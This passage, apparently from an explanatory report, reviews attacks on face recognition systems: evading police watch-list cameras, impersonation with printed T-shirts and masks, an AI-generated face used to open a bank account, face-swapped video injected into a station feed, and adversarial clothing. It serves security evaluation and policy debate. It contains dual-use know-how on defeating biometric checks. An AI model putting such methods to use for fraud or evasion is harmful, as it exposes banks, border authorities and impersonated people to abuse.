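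In the same test, the software also missed some people who weren't trying to avoid it. The police had recorded 401 volunteers walking past cameras in London in 2022, with instructions to walk normally and not look down at their phones. The software recognised listed volunteers 89% of the time, with rates from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date.

A dodging attack lowers this recognition rate for the person who carries it out. It doesn't change the length of the list or the false match rate for anyone else, so the number of false alerts stays the same and the alert log contains no trace of the attack. An impersonation attack changes a single comparison. If someone who isn't on the list alters her face so that it matches one entry with probability a, her chance of causing an alert becomes

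1 − (1 − a)(1 − F)^(N − 1)

where F is the false match rate and N is the number of entries. If a is 30%, her chance rises from 1% to about 31%. The harm may then fall on the person she imitates. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false alert can log someone as present at a place where they never were.

An altered photograph in the database would have a longer effect than a disguise. If the operator enrolled one for a wanted person, every camera using that database might miss her, even when she wore nothing unusual. This would be difficult if the police took the photograph themselves, but easier if the operator used pictures from her own social media account.

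The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers actual use in London. Its entries from January to 7 September add up to 13 confirmed false alerts among about 4 million faces, or roughly 1 in 310,000, with watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 entries. The entries only describe alerts, so they don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Misses are also unknown for a British Transport Police pilot that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, or perhaps the system failed to recognise those who did.

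The Metropolitan Police set the match threshold at 0.64. Biometric Update reports that an earlier official test found no false matches at 0.64 or above, even with a list of 178,000 images. False matches were more common at 0.58 and 0.56, and they affected Black people more often. The strict setting therefore protects innocent passers-by, but it also makes dodging easier, as strict thresholds usually do.

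Shops also use watch-lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, confronted customers and sometimes banned them because of false matches. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

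### Border gates and online accounts

At a border gate or in a banking app, an attack usually has to change only one score. Ordinary false non-matches can also harm people. Schneier's *Failures in Face Recognition* discusses reports of people with facial differences who couldn't use public services or had trouble with financial ones because the software failed to verify them. Stricter settings to keep attackers out could make such failures more common.

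An attacker may be able to pass as someone else without a computed perturbation, by wearing a T-shirt with a human face printed on it. Border authorities have identified such shirts as a possible means of attack. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) studied them using 1,608 images of eight people wearing 100 different shirts. On average, three open-source face detectors found over 99% of the printed faces, a result that *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) had already reported.

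A detector only locates faces, and the system then has to choose which one to compare. Unless the wearers hid their own faces, the detectors nearly always found those as well as the printed ones. In tests where the shirt carried the same photograph as the identity document, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of the attacks when the printed face was compared. The share of attempts that would open a gate could be lower, because the system might compare the wearer's own face instead.

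Ibsen and colleagues also review tests of other physical attacks. The table shows how often recognition software accepted each attack as the target person when it had no separate check for attacks.

| Attack | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Printed photographs and screens | over 90%, with a few exceptions |
| 3D masks | over 78% for most algorithms |
| Custom silicone masks, false match rate 1 in 1,000 | up to 28.2% |
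| Custom silicone masks, false match rate 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Printed T-shirts | about 99% |

The figures come from different systems and thresholds, so they aren't a reliable ranking of the attacks. But they show why a computed pattern may not appeal to a fraudster. Sharif and colleagues' patterned eyeglasses, by comparison, often failed at impersonation even against small research networks.

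Existing detection methods had trouble with the T-shirts. The best of five missed about 12.5% of attacks when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged the same percentage of genuine images. Ibsen and colleagues developed a simpler check that uses the whole picture instead of a crop of the face. One program outlines the person and another outlines each face. If the top of the lowest face is far below the top of the person, the system treats the image as an attack.

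This check separated the attacks from 152 genuine images without error. Even if the genuine images were independent, this result would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 2%. They are not fully independent, since they show only 19 people, all in one bright room against a white wall. The method also assumes that one person is in view. A child standing in front of a parent could look like an attack, because the child's face is far below the top of the parent's head.

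### An invented customer and a substituted face

Jake Moore, a security adviser at the software company ESET, demonstrated two other weaknesses in 2026. In the first, he opened a bank account for a person who doesn't exist. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, reports that the bank's identity check accepted an AI-generated face as a real customer. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* adds that he used a doctored identity document and fed generated video into the liveness check. He then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method.

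A better recognition model would not solve this problem, because once a bank has stored an invented face, any later login with that face is a correct match. The bank has to detect the fraud at enrolment, for example by confirming the document with the authority that issued it.

Moore's second demonstration took place at a London railway station with the operators' consent, according to eGospodarka.pl's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* (2026). After he joined the watch-list, the face recognition system recognised him reliably under normal conditions. He then used software to replace his face with Tom Cruise's in the video before it reached the system, which gave no alert.

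The recognition model never received a picture of Moore's face, so its failure to recognise him is not evidence of how well it resists perturbations. The weakness was in the connection between the camera and the software. A passer-by normally has no access to that connection, but a dishonest employee or someone who had broken into the network might. Neither demonstration provides a success rate, because the accounts omit the number of attempts Moore made. ESET sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

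### Searches of stored photographs

An investigator searching stored photographs submits a picture of an unknown person and receives possible matches. If the right person is missing from the results, the investigator may never find out. A false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video of the suspect showed a woman who wasn't pregnant.

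These were ordinary misidentifications. To cause one deliberately, an attacker would have to control either the picture the investigator submits or a photograph in the database. People can alter the pictures they post online to avoid being recognized, but these changes often fail against newer models.

An investigator with a small, blurred picture may also try to sharpen it with image-restoration software before the search. Many different sharp faces could have produced the same blurred picture, but a program that always gives the same answer for the same input can return only one of them. For a slightly different input, it may return a very different face.

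*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* proves that this sensitivity is unavoidable for such programs if their output is both realistic and faithful to the input:

K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

Here K is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. W measures how much the program's pairs of blurred and restored pictures differ statistically from real pairs of blurred and sharp ones. The numbers m₁ and m₂ are positive constants for a given restoration task. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit, so there must be small changes to some inputs that greatly alter the output.

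To test this on faces, the researchers shrank 1,000 celebrity portraits to 32 by 32 pixels and added noise. GFPGAN, a restoration network, enlarged them to 512 by 512. The attack altered each small picture, with a budget of 16/255, to make a gender classifier label the restored face "female". A different classifier labelled 63.3% of the restored faces "female" without the attack and 72.2% with it, so the attack moved a net 24% of the faces first labelled "male" into the other class.

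The altered inputs looked almost the same as the originals, but the change was visible in the restored pictures, some of which gained make-up or jewellery. The attack failed against a network that produces blurrier faces, where the share of "female" labels fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. GFPGAN was also more vulnerable than that network when the researchers aimed for older faces.

A suspect on a street camera can't make such precise changes to the recorded file. A more practical concern is that the details in a restored face are guesses even when nobody has attacked the picture. The researchers made small changes to one blurred portrait and obtained faces with different apparent genders and different hair, all plausible versions of the same person. An investigator who searched with just one of them could easily be looking for the wrong face.

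### Clothes that claim to defeat cameras

Several brands now sell clothes with patterns meant to confuse recognition software. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter wore some of them past a home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. All the garments from two of the brands prevented the alert, but they didn't fool a program that detects body poses. A pair of glasses that interferes with infrared light didn't prevent the alert, but it stopped her phone from recognising her face.

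The garments succeeded against person detection in that test, but a separate face detector might still have found her face. The result for the glasses may not apply to cameras that rely on visible light. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* repeats a warning that a controlled test against one detection model can't prove that a garment will work in public, where lighting and camera position vary.

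Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, provide better evidence. They asked designers to create disguises without using any knowledge of recognition models, then filmed 39 people wearing them at a simulated access gate. They tested only open-source models. For white participants in the most effective disguise, the best setup from late 2022 recognised 18%, and the best from early 2024 recognised 76%. Because these are the best of many setups, a typical system would probably have done worse in both years.

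The newer models were still less accurate with longer lists. With 3,000 people added to the database, one of the newer setups recognised only 20% of white participants in that disguise, down from 62%. It still recognised 95% without a disguise. London's watch-lists are several times longer than that database. Two of the disguises, however, cast light on the face and sometimes made Black participants easier to recognise.

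Petrelli and colleagues conclude that computed perturbations work well on image files, but that tests of them don't capture the complexity of live recognition. In their early tests, two models did worse in a corridor and a hall than at the gate, so testers may attribute a failure to a disguise when bad light or a steep camera angle would have caused it anyway.

Security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) suspects that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater" in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*. He sees no reason to trust it without serious testing, and adds that a software update could make even a garment that passed ineffective. The recognition company NtechLab says that its software works on people in such clothes, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab's claim needs independent testing,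 as do the fashion brands' claims.

### Rules and test standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attack, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The Act classes remote biometric identification, which includes watch-list cameras, as high-risk. It exempts software whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, so many bank and border checks fall outside this category. The resilience requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote identification.

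The Act doesn't govern police cameras in London. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues in the Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that the Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition without clear legal authority.

The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 19795-2, the international standards for testing biometric accuracy. It did not instruct its volunteers to avoid recognition, so the 89% result does not show how well the software would resist a dodging attack. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers attacks presented to the camera. The T-shirt study used a measure from this standard, the share of impersonation attacks that a system accepts. Moore's substituted video reached the software without passing through the camera, so a test that only presents masks and prints to the camera would not reveal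 that weakness.

### What can a human reviewer catch?

A human reviewer can catch some false matches, but only if the system reports them. The Metropolitan Police's report for 2025 recorded ten false alerts among 3.1 million faces. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, officers dismissed four of the alerts before approaching anyone, and in the other six they spoke to the person for less than five minutes. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten involved Black people, though the force considers the sample too small to show a bias.

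Officers don't always correct the software so quickly. South East Londoner describes how officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Evidence against the match was also available in Woodruff's case. A reviewer who trusts the software may look for reasons to accept its answer.

The proportion of alerts that are false could affect how carefully officers check them. In the example with 200 false alerts, if ten wanted people walked past and the system recognised nine, more than 95% of the alerts would be wrong, and officers might start to ignore them. In London in 2025, only 0.56% of alerts were false, so officers might come to expect every alert to be right.

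Reviewers should be good at noticing a subtle impersonation attack, because the altered face still looks like the attacker and not like the person on the list. Someone watching a border gate would also notice a face printed on a T-shirt. Ordinary false matches are harder to spot because they often involve people who look alike. Reviewers can't correct a missed match, because it produces no alert.

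Substituted video may also deceive human reviewers. WeLiveSecurity says that anyone searching for Moore on the station's screens would have seen the actor, while Biometric Update says that the video looked normal to human operators. The operators might have recognised Moore if they were watching the original video, but the altered version would have given them no better information than the software had.

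Petrelli and colleagues consider human supervision essential because misidentifications occur even without disguises. The benefit of this supervision still needs to be measured, and the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation did not cover it.

### A security flaw, a minor threat or a check on surveillance?

Moore and ESET consider these weaknesses a security flaw and want companies to test their systems with simulated attacks. These tests should also include perturbations, because a company that tests only for prints and masks could mistake a lack of known attacks for security. A successful dodging attack triggers no alert, so counts of known incidents can't show how often it happens.

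Computed perturbations are arguably a minor threat to banks and border gates that fraudsters can still fool with simpler methods, such as printed faces or generated video. None of the arrests, alerts and demonstrations described above involved a computed perturbation. The threat may grow as those systems improve, since attackers will then have more reason to use subtler methods. It is arguably greater for watch-list cameras, because a person who wants to avoid attention may prefer an unobtrusive pattern to a covered face.

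Opponents of live facial recognition see the ability to avoid it as a safeguard. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, calls the technology a tool of mass surveillance. Rachele Didero, founder of the clothing brand Cap_able, argues that people can refuse cookies online but can't opt out of cameras in the street. This is a serious argument for giving people a way to refuse, but clothing is a poor way to do it because it can protect only the wearer and wanted people can use it too. The Week reports that Nick Tidball, co-founder of another clothing brand, expects that garments that worked could face a ban.

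Clothing can still be useful as a visible protest, even when it doesn't prevent recognition. The danger, as with cloaked photographs, is that people will trust it when it doesn't work. The wearer usually can't tell whether she has been recognised, because the camera looks the same from the street either way.
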